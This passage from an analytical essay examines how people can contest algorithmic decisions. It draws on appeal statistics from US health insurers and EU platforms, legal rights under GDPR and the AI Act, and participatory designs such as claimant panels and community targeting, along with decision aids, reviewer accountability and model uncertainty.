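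To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. He counted a case as a success if, for example, the person won a judgment or a settlement of at least $50,000. People who obtained at least some evidence about how the system had treated them succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those who obtained none. Six of the eight failures among people with evidence were claims against online platforms, which failed because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what users post. Good explanations made no visible difference, since people failed in all four cases where the institution explained its decision in detail but they got no evidence.

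Stewart says these figures don't show that access to evidence causes people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. He argues instead that, in fairness, an appeal should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the person couldn't get any.

The success rate is also very uncertain because it comes from only 11 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 41%. Another of his tables lists 13 finished cases without access, not 11. He coded all the cases himself. When it was unclear how much evidence people had, he counted them as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which comes close to sorting cases by how good they were. Nobody in these cases used a testing tool like the one he proposes, so they can't show whether 50 queries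 would help a shift worker with no lawyer.

### What people want from a review

Appeals may be worth having even apart from the errors they correct, if they make people feel fairly treated. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, tested this in an online experiment that varied whether people got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether they could appeal. Explanations and appeals made the information and the procedure seem fairer, but the experiment found no evidence that human oversight did. A later study in the same thesis did find that human involvement made decisions seem fairer, and that people's views depended on who the human was, what type of model was used and where its data came from. Simply involving a human may therefore do little to reassure people.

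Interviews give a better idea of the kind of review people want. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. They asked each to imagine that a risk-scoring system had flagged the home as an illegal holiday let, a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not used. The participants wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the decision, which a letter listing factors doesn't allow. They also wanted support in contesting it, including from other people in the same position, and to know who was responsible for what.

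These participants were potential rather than actual subjects of such a decision, and people facing a real fine might have cared more about speed or cost. Yurrita and colleagues also cite earlier studies to warn that some ways of contesting decisions neither make the process seem more legitimate nor make people feel they had more say.

### What the overturn rate measures

Institutions often publish the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change. On its own, a high rate doesn't show that the model is bad or that the appeals process is good, and a low rate doesn't show that the original decisions were sound.

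The benefits office refuses 2,000 people a year, 300 of them wrongly. Suppose that 30% of the wrongly refused appeal, along with 5% of the 1,700 rightly refused. That makes 90 appeals that should succeed and 85 that should fail. A perfect reviewer would overturn 90 of the 175, an overturn rate of 51%, although the error rate among all refusals is 15%. The appeals would correct 30% of the errors, leaving 210 wrongly refused people without benefits.

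In general, if e is the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and b the share of rightly refused people who do, a perfect reviewer's overturn rate is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

For a given e, the overturn rate depends only on the ratio of a to b, and the share of errors corrected is a. The office can therefore keep the same overturn rate while correcting far fewer errors, as the second row of this table shows.

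| Wrongly refused who appeal | Rightly refused who appeal | Overturn rate | Errors left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (90 people) | 5% (85 people) | 51% | 210 |
| 10% (30 people) | about 1.7% (28 people) | 52% | 270 |
| 30% (90 people) | 1% (17 people) | 84% | 210 |
| 30% (90 people) | 20% (340 people) | 21% | 210 |

The model is equally bad in every row. In the last row, a welfare charity might have encouraged everyone to appeal just in case, and the office could cite its 21% overturn rate as a sign of improvement.

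The office could instead review every refusal without waiting for an appeal. A perfect reviewer would correct all 300 errors. At half an hour a file, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, compared with about 88 hours for the 175 appeals. Each of the 210 extra corrections would take a little over four hours of staff time, which doesn't seem much to get someone a year's benefit they were entitled to.

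Real reviewers are less reliable, and one who sees only the file that the model saw will find the same £2,400 in it, whereas people who appeal bring payslips. Automatic review would still correct more errors than appeals do in this example if it caught more than 30% of them. If it caught half, 150 people would get their money. But if reviewers wrongly accepted 5% of the 1,700 ineligible applicants, the office would pay 85 people who don't qualify. The office could improve both figures by having the reviewer phone applicants before deciding, and it should keep appeals for those whom the review misses.

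Medicare Advantage's automatic independent review is much narrower than this, because patients who never appeal get nothing from it.

### Appeals against American health insurers

The best figures on real appeals come from American health insurance, where insurers must report some of them. Many treatments need prior authorisation, which is the insurer's approval in advance. In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for it, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

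Appeals are far rarer in the Marketplace, where people buy their own plans under the Affordable Care Act. In 2024, insurers there refused about 85 million in-network claims for treatment that patients had already received, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals. Insurers upheld 165,863 of the refusals that patients appealed, or 63%, although KFF puts the share at 66%.

| Refusals | Share appealed | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of all refusals |
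|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Marketplace, in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 37% | 0.1% |

The figures for nursing facilities come from a summary by PALTmed (2026), a professional association for long-term care, of a government report, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

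Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 80.7% of the refusals that patients appealed, but this rate tells us very little about how many refusals were wrong overall. If every reviewer was right, at least 9.3% of all refusals were wrong, because insurers reversed that many. Nobody reviewed the 88.5% that patients didn't appeal, and if all of those were wrong too, the error rate would be about 98%. The true rate is surely somewhere between the two. KFF adds that an insurer may overturn a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable given the papers available.

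The rate also varies too much by insurer and type of care for a single average to be very informative. In 2024 it ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Plans overturned 95% of appealed refusals for nursing facilities, but only 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA).

KFF has since collected figures for 2025 from the largest insurers. These insurers overturned 67% of appealed prior-authorisation refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the Marketplace. The 67% leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so it doesn't show that appeals in Medicare Advantage have become less successful since 2024. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals these percentages are based on, so one that reports overturning 0% may have rejected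 every appeal or received none.

KFF's figures don't separate refusals made by software from those made by people. Insurers use AI to review requests, but the data can't show whether its refusals are overturned on appeal more or less often than those made by people. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI.

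### Appeals against content moderation in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or make content harder to find. In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million such decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, a blogger who analysed the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025, calculated that those disclosing outcomes fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of these complaints. Google Search received another 17.8 million but did not disclose the outcomes.

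These totals combine decisions by software and by human moderators, so they aren't overturn rates for automated moderation. The platforms also report these figures themselves. A platform can have a high overturn rate because it removes posts carelessly and restores them on request, or because it removes few posts but takes complaints seriously.

Users who lose an appeal to a platform can go to an independent dispute body, but a win there may not show whether the original decision was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a large number of default decisions, in which the Centre rules for the user without reviewing the disputed content because the platform never sent it. Users understandably write to the Centre every week to complain about the process.

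### The right to appeal in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation that relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision must at least let that person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. If the organisation relies on a national law, as a benefits office normally would, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

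The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an institution can have a caseworker glance at each refusal and then argue that a human decided. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on it. Stewart notes that the ruling did not address whether people may test the system. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the evidence they need. The most useful of these for the shift worker is probably her ordinary right under the GDPR to see the data an organisation holds about her and have mistakes corrected.

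Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the institution what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a human made the final decision. This right does not include an appeal, so it has all the limits described above.

Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits count as high-risk. The main duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether the right in Article 86 was also postponed, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from those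 duties but covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An applicant would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so an organisation shouldn't be able to avoid these duties by having a caseworker approve refusals without reading them.

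California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses that already do so have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't bind public agencies, so they wouldn't cover a state benefits office. A business must tell people in advance that it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and in general let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

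## Giving affected people authority over the decision

A benefits office may have every fact about an applicant right and still refuse her because of where it set its threshold. For example, a model might put her chance of being eligible at 0.38 when the office refuses anyone at 0.4 or below. She would lose her appeal if the reviewer had no power to use another threshold. She could object to the threshold in a report, but the office could agree that it is hard on people like her and keep it anyway. To change it, she would need some authority over the rule, alone or with others.

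People affected by automated decisions seldom have authority over them. In *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) collected 96 cases in which people without formal power responded to harm from an algorithm, for example by publicising it, going to court or feeding the system misleading data. They note that even when institutions let the public take part in AI projects, participants rarely control the decisions.

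### How much power each form moves

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an essay on American city planning, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens gained. She counted consultation as tokenism, because officials who consult people remain free to ignore them. A similar ranking works for automated decisions:

| Form | What it would mean at the benefits office | What the office could still do alone |
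|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The office asks a panel of claimants about the threshold | Set any threshold it likes |
| Opt-out | An applicant can have a caseworker decide her claim without the model | Decide her claim, and use the model on everyone else |
| Individual choice | An applicant chooses between a small payment now and a full assessment in two months | Decide which options to offer |
| Veto | The panel can block a new threshold | Keep the old one |
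| Vote on the rule | Claimants cast some or all of the votes that set the threshold | Apply the threshold to each case |
| Allocation by the community | Neighbourhood meetings decide who receives the benefit | Set the budget |

The order is only rough. A patient who chooses her own treatment has a lot of control over that one choice but none over which treatments the hospital offers, while a panel member has a small share of control over thousands of cases.

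A veto can give affected people much less power than it seems to. If the claimants' panel can only block changes, it can stop the office from making the threshold stricter, but it can't help the 300 eligible people whom the present threshold turns away. The panel would have far more power if the threshold expired every year unless the panel renewed it.

An opt-out doesn't settle who gets the benefit, and the caseworker may be no more accurate than the model. The opt-out also works only if the alternative is usable. If a tenth of the office's 20,000 applicants opted out and each file took half an hour, caseworkers would need 1,000 extra hours a year. An office that didn't provide those hours could still formally offer the opt-out while letting the wait for a caseworker grow to six months.

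People who withdraw together can sometimes force a change. DeVrio and colleagues describe Uber and Lyft drivers who agreed to switch off their apps at the same time, so that the software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares. This worked because the companies needed drivers. People applying for benefits lack this leverage because the benefits office doesn't need them to apply.

### Arguments for and against moving authority

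One argument for giving affected people authority is that they know things the institution doesn't. For example, a panel of claimants would probably ask at its first meeting how the model handles two wage payments in one month. Such knowledge is a reason to give claimants authority when it's hard to put on a form, or when the institution has heard it and doesn't act. Otherwise it's only a reason to listen to them, since they could supply it through reports while the office kept every decision.

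Incentives seem to be a better argument for giving affected people authority. An office that sets the threshold alone will tend to discount wrongful refusals, because the harm falls on other people. A panel made up only of claimants would tend to discount the office's losses in the same way, so the argument supports having the office and claimants set the threshold together.

Another argument for giving affected people authority is legitimacy. People may accept an unwelcome decision more readily if somebody like them helped write the rule, and many would say that those who live under a rule deserve a say in it even if their involvement doesn't improve it. However, a more popular system may make just as many mistakes, and satisfaction and accuracy have diverged in trials.

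The first objection is that members may have conflicts of interest, since a claimant on the panel may gain from a looser threshold. The panel can reduce this problem by deciding only general rules and never the claim of a member or a member's relative. Some conflict remains because a member may apply again next year under the rules she helped set. But the office's finance director also has an interest in the outcome, and nobody treats that as a reason to exclude him.

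Exercising authority also takes work, and someone who has shifts to cover and a parent to look after may not want to spend her evenings on a model's error rates. The amount of work depends a lot on how people are asked to decide. A panel of twelve that meets four times a year for three hours takes 144 hours. If the office instead asked each of its 20,000 applicants to spend 20 minutes choosing between options, that would take almost 6,700 hours, which would be harder to pay for.

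Some people can use authority much more easily than others. In the benefits office, 4,000 applicants read the local language poorly, so offering them a choice in a four-page letter gives them very little authority. On a panel, a confident welfare adviser may speak for everybody. Interpreters, reserved seats and choosing members by lot all help, but they don't make people equally persuasive.

The worst use of authority is to shift blame onto the people who receive it. If a claimants' panel has approved the threshold, the office can tell wrongly refused applicants that their own representatives chose it, even if the panel never saw the figures that would have revealed the fault. The terms of the transfer should therefore keep the office responsible for the model's accuracy, for the information the panel receives and for correcting mistakes. A panel that can't get the information it needs would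 do better to decline the authority.

### Patients choosing their own treatment

Medicine has the best experiments on individual choice. Patients already have the legal power to refuse an operation, so trials there usually test whether help with the decision lets them use that power better.

*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 129 people with advanced knee arthritis who were considering a knee replacement at a clinic in Texas. All received a digital lesson on the condition and its treatments. The 69 in the intervention group also rated their own preferences, such as how much surgical risk they would accept, and received a report with a model's estimates of how likely surgery was to help them or cause complications. The surgeon received the same report and went through it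 with the patient.

The same team then ran a larger trial with 201 patients, described in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025). "Digital twin" is the team's name for the model's simulation of an individual patient. The knee scores below come from the patients' own answers and run from 0 (total disability) to 100 (perfect health).

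| | 2021, decision aid | 2021, lesson only | 2025, decision aid | 2025, lesson only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality, out of 100 | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Knee score at the start | 38.8 | 35.7 | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| Knee score at 3 months | – | – | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Knee score at last follow-up | 50.7 (4–6 months) | 42.8 (4–6 months) | 69.5 (6–9 months) | 47.0 (6–9 months) |
| Had a knee replaced | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |

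"Decision quality" was measured by asking patients five questions about the consultation, such as whether the surgeon offered them a choice, discussed the pros and cons and asked what they preferred. A patient could score 100 and then choose an operation that left her worse off. The result is good evidence that the decision aid led to fuller conversations, but it doesn't directly measure whether patients chose the treatment that would turn out better for them.

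The knee scores come closer to that, but they are hard to interpret. In the 2021 trial, patients with the decision aid improved by 4.9 points more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 9.0). However, 36% of the patients with the aid had commercial insurance, compared with 15% of the others, a difference Jayakumar and colleagues describe as "slightly more common" in the intervention group. People with better insurance may well recover better for reasons unrelated to the aid.

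In the 2025 trial, the gap at six to nine months was 22.5 points, far too large to come from better decisions about surgery. About ten more patients in every hundred had the operation in the group with the decision aid. Even if each extra operation had raised a knee's score from 38 to a perfect score, the group's average would have risen by only about 6 points. Jayakumar and colleagues also found that within that group, patients who had surgery and patients who didn't had very similar final scores. They suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to stick to their treatment plans. Patients who knew they had received the special report may also have rated their knees more generously, or surgeons, who knew who was in which group, may have given them more attention. A trial that measured how far patients could walk, with an assessor who didn't know their group, would help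 separate these explanations.

Neither trial measured the AI's effect separately, because the same patients received both the preference questions and the predictions. The developers trained the model on more than 700,000 people who had their knees replaced, so it can estimate how patients would do with a new knee but not without one, and they need both estimates to choose. Two of the researchers helped develop the tool, and their university has a royalty agreement with the company that sells it, though neither researcher has a personal financial interest.

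A Danish trial of a decision aid without AI found much less benefit. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, randomly assigned 20 surgeons either to use a booklet with their patients during the consultation or to consult as usual. Under the trial's stricter test of decision quality, a patient passed only if she scored above 60% on questions about the treatments and received the treatment she preferred. Of the 581 patients, 43% passed in the booklet group and 44% in the other. The score for the conversation, which resembles the one used in Texas, was 63 against 60, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the booklet took about four minutes longer.

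The Texas patients had studied the material before they saw the surgeon, whereas the Danish patients first saw it in the consultation, which may explain some of the difference. Staff enthusiasm at a clinic where the tool's developers worked may also explain some of it.

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the Cochrane research network, combined the results of 209 randomised trials, which had 107,698 participants in total. Most of the aids did not involve AI. Compared with people who received usual care, which sometimes meant no information, people who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale. They were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately and 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. They were also 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, although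 the reviewers were less certain of this result than of the others.

The review found no difference in regret, so the lower regret in the 2025 Texas trial is something of an exception. Its conclusions are about how people choose, and it does not claim that decision aids make people healthier. Another review, *Impact of Decision Aids for Shared Decision-Making*, covered 26 studies of early breast cancer and also reported more confidence in the effects on decisions than in the effects on well-being or quality of life. In a trial that Jayakumar and colleagues cite, another online aid with individual predictions for knee patients did not clearly improve regret, satisfaction or quality of life.

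A well-made decision aid usually leaves people better informed and more involved, though any effect on their health remains uncertain. That is a good reason for an institution that already lets people choose to offer one, but not a reason to let benefit applicants decide their own claims. A knee patient has every reason to want the right answer, because she bears most of the harm from having a needless operation or going without a useful one. A benefit applicant loses if the office wrongly refuses her but gains if it wrongly pays her.

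### Villages choosing who is poor

Governments in poorer countries often can't check incomes, because many people work informally and have no payslips. They can instead ask the neighbours or use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how much a household consumes from things an official can see, such as what the household owns.

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, compared the two methods in an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages. In some villages, the formula picked the households that would receive a payment. In others, residents met and ranked everyone from richest to poorest. A third group used a hybrid of the two. The researchers counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices.

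By that measure, the residents and the hybrid were somewhat less accurate than the formula, but not by enough to significantly affect poverty under a typical programme. The researchers found that village leaders' favouritism towards their friends did not explain the lower accuracy. Villagers seemed instead to have a different idea of poverty. According to an earlier version of the paper by Alatas and colleagues, the villagers' lists more closely matched how individual residents ranked one another and how people rated their own position than consumption did.

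This makes the accuracy result less clear-cut, because the researchers judged the formula on consumption, which it was built to predict. If a widow with no relatives consumes as much this month as her neighbour but has nobody to turn to when she falls ill, the village may be right to rank her as poorer. The government may also be right to insist on one definition for the whole country. Statistics can't determine which of them should define poverty, and giving the village authority over the ranking also gives it some say in the definition.

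Villagers were happier with both the lists and the process when the community drew up the lists, even though those lists were less accurate.

In a later experiment in Niger, reported in *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, Premand and Schnitzer (2021) randomly assigned villages in a national cash-transfer programme to community selection, a proxy means test, or a formula meant to find households short of food. The proxy means test was again better than the community at finding households with low consumption. But this time, people who had not been chosen considered the formulas more legitimate than the community's choice. Premand and Schnitzer found signs that people had manipulated the community process and that the people choosing lacked information about some households.

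| | Accuracy, judged by consumption | Satisfaction or legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Formula somewhat better | Community selection better |
| Niger | Formula better | Formulas better, according to those not chosen |

The stakes probably explain some of the difference. The Indonesian households were competing for a single payment of about $3, while Niger's programme paid every month for two years, so people in Niger had much more to gain by cheating. The two measures also differ, and people who miss out are harder to please than a village as a whole. Whatever the reason, an institution can't assume that people will prefer a decision because their neighbours made it.

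A companion report on Indonesia for the evaluation organisation 3ie, also called *Targeting the poor*, tested self-targeting, a form of individual choice in which people decide whether to apply. Self-targeting reached poorer households than officials did by applying the formula to everyone, and it cost less to run. Richer people presumably thought the payment wasn't worth the trouble. The method gives applicants no control over the final decision, and it relies on the effort of applying to deter people who don't need the payment. In a benefits office, a long form that deters people who read poorly would keep out some who need the benefit.

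### Writing the rule together

Another option, between having people choose for themselves and having them choose among their neighbours, is to let them decide the rule and have the institution apply it.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried giving affected people authority over a decision in *WeBuildAI*, a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to organisations serving people in need. Deciding which organisation gets each donation means weighing how close it is, how poor it is and how long it has gone without one. The researchers asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff how to set these priorities. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary recipients, and software learned each person's priorities from those choices. They also wrote their own scoring rules, then picked whichever version represented their views better.

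For every new donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings by a Borda count, in which an organisation earns more points the higher it ranks on each list. Suppose three models rank a shelter, a school and a church, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. If the shelter comes first once and second twice, it earns four points. If the school comes first twice and third once, it also earns four, and the church gets the remaining point. So a recipient that everybody finds acceptable can do as well as one that most people prefer and one person opposes. The participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count, and they gave the most weight to the staff.

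When the researchers ran the system on past donations, it sent more food to areas with greater poverty and poorer access to food, without making volunteers drive much further. This was a simulation, and there were few participants. In use, a member of staff would still choose from the recommended recipients, so the participants had authority over the ranking but not over the final choice. The design is attractive because the models can keep voting without further input from the participants, which saves them work. But the charity would need to ask them again from time to time, because people change their minds when they see what their rules do.

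The stakes were higher when the United States rewrote its rules for allocating kidneys from dead donors, a process David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). There are never enough kidneys, so giving one to a patient means another goes without. An early proposal would have given great weight to how many extra years of life each transplant was likely to produce. This would have saved more years of life in total, but moved many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Patients and others objected at public hearings.

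The debate lasted about ten years. Under the rules that took effect in December 2014, a formula's prediction of survival after a transplant matters mainly for the best fifth of kidneys, which go first to the fifth of patients with the longest predicted survival. The rules also count waiting time from the day a patient started dialysis, even if her doctor didn't put her on the list until years later. This helped patients whose doctors had been slow to refer them, a group that was more often Black.

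Patients and donors' families had seats and votes on the bodies that debated the rules, but they were a minority, and the transplant network's board made the final decision. They still had influence, partly because analysts simulated how each proposal would affect patients of different ages and races and published the results, so a patient with no training in statistics could see how a rule would affect people like her. But people whose doctors had never mentioned a transplant were unlikely to be at the hearings, and a vote among patients already on a waiting list can't represent those who never reached it.

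### Amsterdam's council of welfare clients

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check illustrates the limits of consultation. Smart Check was a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look before the city paid. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the city's careful approach. Officials took outside advice, tested the model for bias and adjusted it when they found some. They also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on welfare and their advocates.

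The council objected to the project, but the city ran a live pilot in 2023 anyway. During the pilot, the model showed new biases, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city then dropped the project.

A veto would have spared the applicants whom the pilot wrongly flagged, but the council couldn't have known how the pilot would go. A body that can veto tests as well as permanent systems may also block a model that would have treated its members better than caseworkers do. It would have been better to give the council a veto over permanent use only, along with the right to set the conditions of any pilot, such as the error rate at which it must stop.

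Public agencies often don't even consult affected people. In *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 people at three American agencies about how they decide whether to build or adopt AI tools. Most described their contact with affected communities as very limited, heavily constrained or non-existent. They were experts in running agencies or developing technology, and felt ill-equipped to choose which groups to approach, maintain relationships with them or address the difference in power.

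Some also complained that contracts with private suppliers left them unable to question how a tool worked. An agency can't give a panel of claimants real authority over a model if its contract leaves it with none, so it has to settle what the panel may see and change before it signs. Three of the 19 agencies that the researchers found agreed to take part, so these three may well be more open than most.

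### Making the decision-maker answer for errors

An institution can hold the person who already has the power accountable for errors, instead of giving power to the people who suffer from them. If this makes caseworkers check the model more carefully, applicants benefit without having to attend any meetings.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Their participants carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that usually worked. Sometimes the aid failed to point out a problem, and sometimes it recommended the wrong action although the instruments showed otherwise. The researchers recorded whether people missed the problem in the first case and followed the recommendation in the second. Participants who knew they would have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds.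 Because the effect depended on what people were accountable for, an office that judges its caseworkers mainly by how many files they close may not see the same benefit.

Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), an earlier study by largely the same team, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no difference. However, pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The instruction may have added little to pilots' existing sense of duty. It's also possible that careful people both feel responsible and check things, in which case an institution can't make people careful by announcing a rule. These are small laboratory studies of cockpit tasks, and a caseworker with forty files may not have time to be more careful.

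How people are held accountable also matters. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of many experiments, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think more self-critically if they know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and if they don't know which answer their audience wants. When they know the answer their audience wants, they tend to give it. They also do better when they must justify how they reached a decision than when they must justify only its outcome.

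An office can make decisions worse by blaming reviewers for only one kind of error. Suppose a caseworker reviews the model's 2,000 refusals and her manager blames her only for wrongful payments. Her safest course is to uphold all 2,000, including the 300 that are wrong. If her manager blamed her only for wrongful refusals, her safest course would be to pay everyone, including the 1,700 who don't qualify. Many offices unintentionally come close to the first arrangement because their audits detect only wrongful payments.

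A caseworker may also learn that nobody criticises her for agreeing with the model, whereas overruling it wrongly gets her into trouble. To avoid this, the office could recheck random samples of both the refusals she upheld and those she overturned, and ask her to explain her reasoning in each case. Whoever rechecks them shouldn't know what the model recommended.

People can also be held accountable for decisions they had no real control over. Madeleine Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A caseworker who has three minutes per file and sees only the word "refuse" will take the blame for errors that the developer and her managers caused. Holding her accountable before giving her the time, information and power she needs to overrule the model would be unfair and probably wouldn't reduce the errors.

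### Choosing a form for the benefits office

The evidence suggests four things to settle before an institution decides how much authority to move, and to whom:

1. Who bears the cost of each kind of error?
2. Do those people want the same thing as one another, and as the institution?
3. What do they know that the institution doesn't, and what would they have to learn?
4. What support would they need, and who will pay for it?

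If one person would suffer most of the harm from either error, as a knee patient would, she should usually choose for herself, with help. Members of a community who compete for the same money and know one another's circumstances can rank each other, as long as somebody checks for manipulation. If the two errors harm different groups, neither group should set the rule alone. Consultation may be enough when people have useful knowledge but the institution can show that it already shares their interests.

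At the benefits office, who should have authority depends on the decision. Wrongful refusals harm applicants and taxpayers pay for wrongful payments, so an applicant shouldn't decide her own eligibility and the office shouldn't set the threshold by itself. Neighbourhood meetings would be a poor alternative because people in a city often don't know what their neighbours earn, and an applicant may not want them to find out.

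A shared vote on the threshold suits benefit decisions better. The panel might have six people who have claimed the benefit and six taxpayers drawn by lot, some of whom will have claimed benefits too. Suppose the office tells them that a lower threshold would cut wrongful refusals from 300 to 180 but would also mean paying 400 more people who don't qualify, at £3,000 a year each, or £1.2 million a year in total. The panel has to decide whether it's worth paying more than three ineligible people for each extra eligible one. Once its members agree how bad one error is compared with the other, the office can calculate the threshold.

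If a change needs eight of the twelve votes, neither group can pass one without at least two votes from the other. But a deadlock would leave the present threshold in place, which suits the taxpayers. An independent chair could break the deadlock by choosing one group's final proposal without altering it, which would give both groups a reason to propose something moderate.

The claimants on the panel could decide alone, within a fixed budget, on matters that hardly affect taxpayers, such as the wording of letters and whether the office phones people before refusing them for a missing document. Individual applicants could choose how to provide evidence and whether a caseworker or the model looks at it first.

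The claimants will know a lot about irregular earnings and unreadable letters, but almost nothing about how many refusals are wrong. The office therefore has to recheck a random sample of refusals before the first vote. Otherwise, the panel will see a precise figure for wrongful payments but no figure for wrongful refusals.

The members also need an interpreter where necessary, a statistician who doesn't work for the office, and pay. If each of the twelve spends as long preparing for the meetings as attending them, together they will work 288 hours a year. At £20 an hour the office would pay them £5,760, which is less than it would spend in a year on two wrongful payments.

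## Estimating how uncertain the model is

A panel can agree that a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment. To apply that judgement to an applicant, the office also needs to know how likely she is to be eligible and how far it can rely on that probability, neither of which it can learn from a label such as "ineligible".

### What can be uncertain

Even someone who has the whole file and a perfect model may be uncertain about the outcome, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented cases for which this uncertainty is known exactly. One describes a healthcare company with a 12.3% probability of defaulting on its debts within a year. The description leaves out some of what determines a default, so some companies that fit it default and others don't. The best prediction anyone can make from the description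 alone is "no default", which is wrong 12.3% of the time.

A person's eligibility for a benefit is already settled, but it looks partly random to an office that sees only the file. How much of this uncertainty is unavoidable depends on what information the office collects. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a die, which is random to most people but predictable to someone who could measure every detail of the throw. If the office began asking about refunded expenses, some of the apparent randomness in eligibility would disappear.

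A prediction may also be uncertain because the model was trained on too few similar cases. This is called epistemic uncertainty. For example, only four earlier applicants might have been both paid by the shift and fostering a child. The model will still produce a probability for the fifth. The office can get some idea of how reliable that probability is by training several models on different samples of old cases and checking how much their predictions for her differ. More cases like hers would reduce this uncertainty.

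Finally, the input data may be wrong, incomplete or out of date, like the shift worker's doubled income for March. Gruber and colleagues argue that measurement error, missing data and changes in the world since training don't always fit neatly into the two standard categories. The wrong income doesn't make her eligibility random, and more training cases wouldn't correct it.

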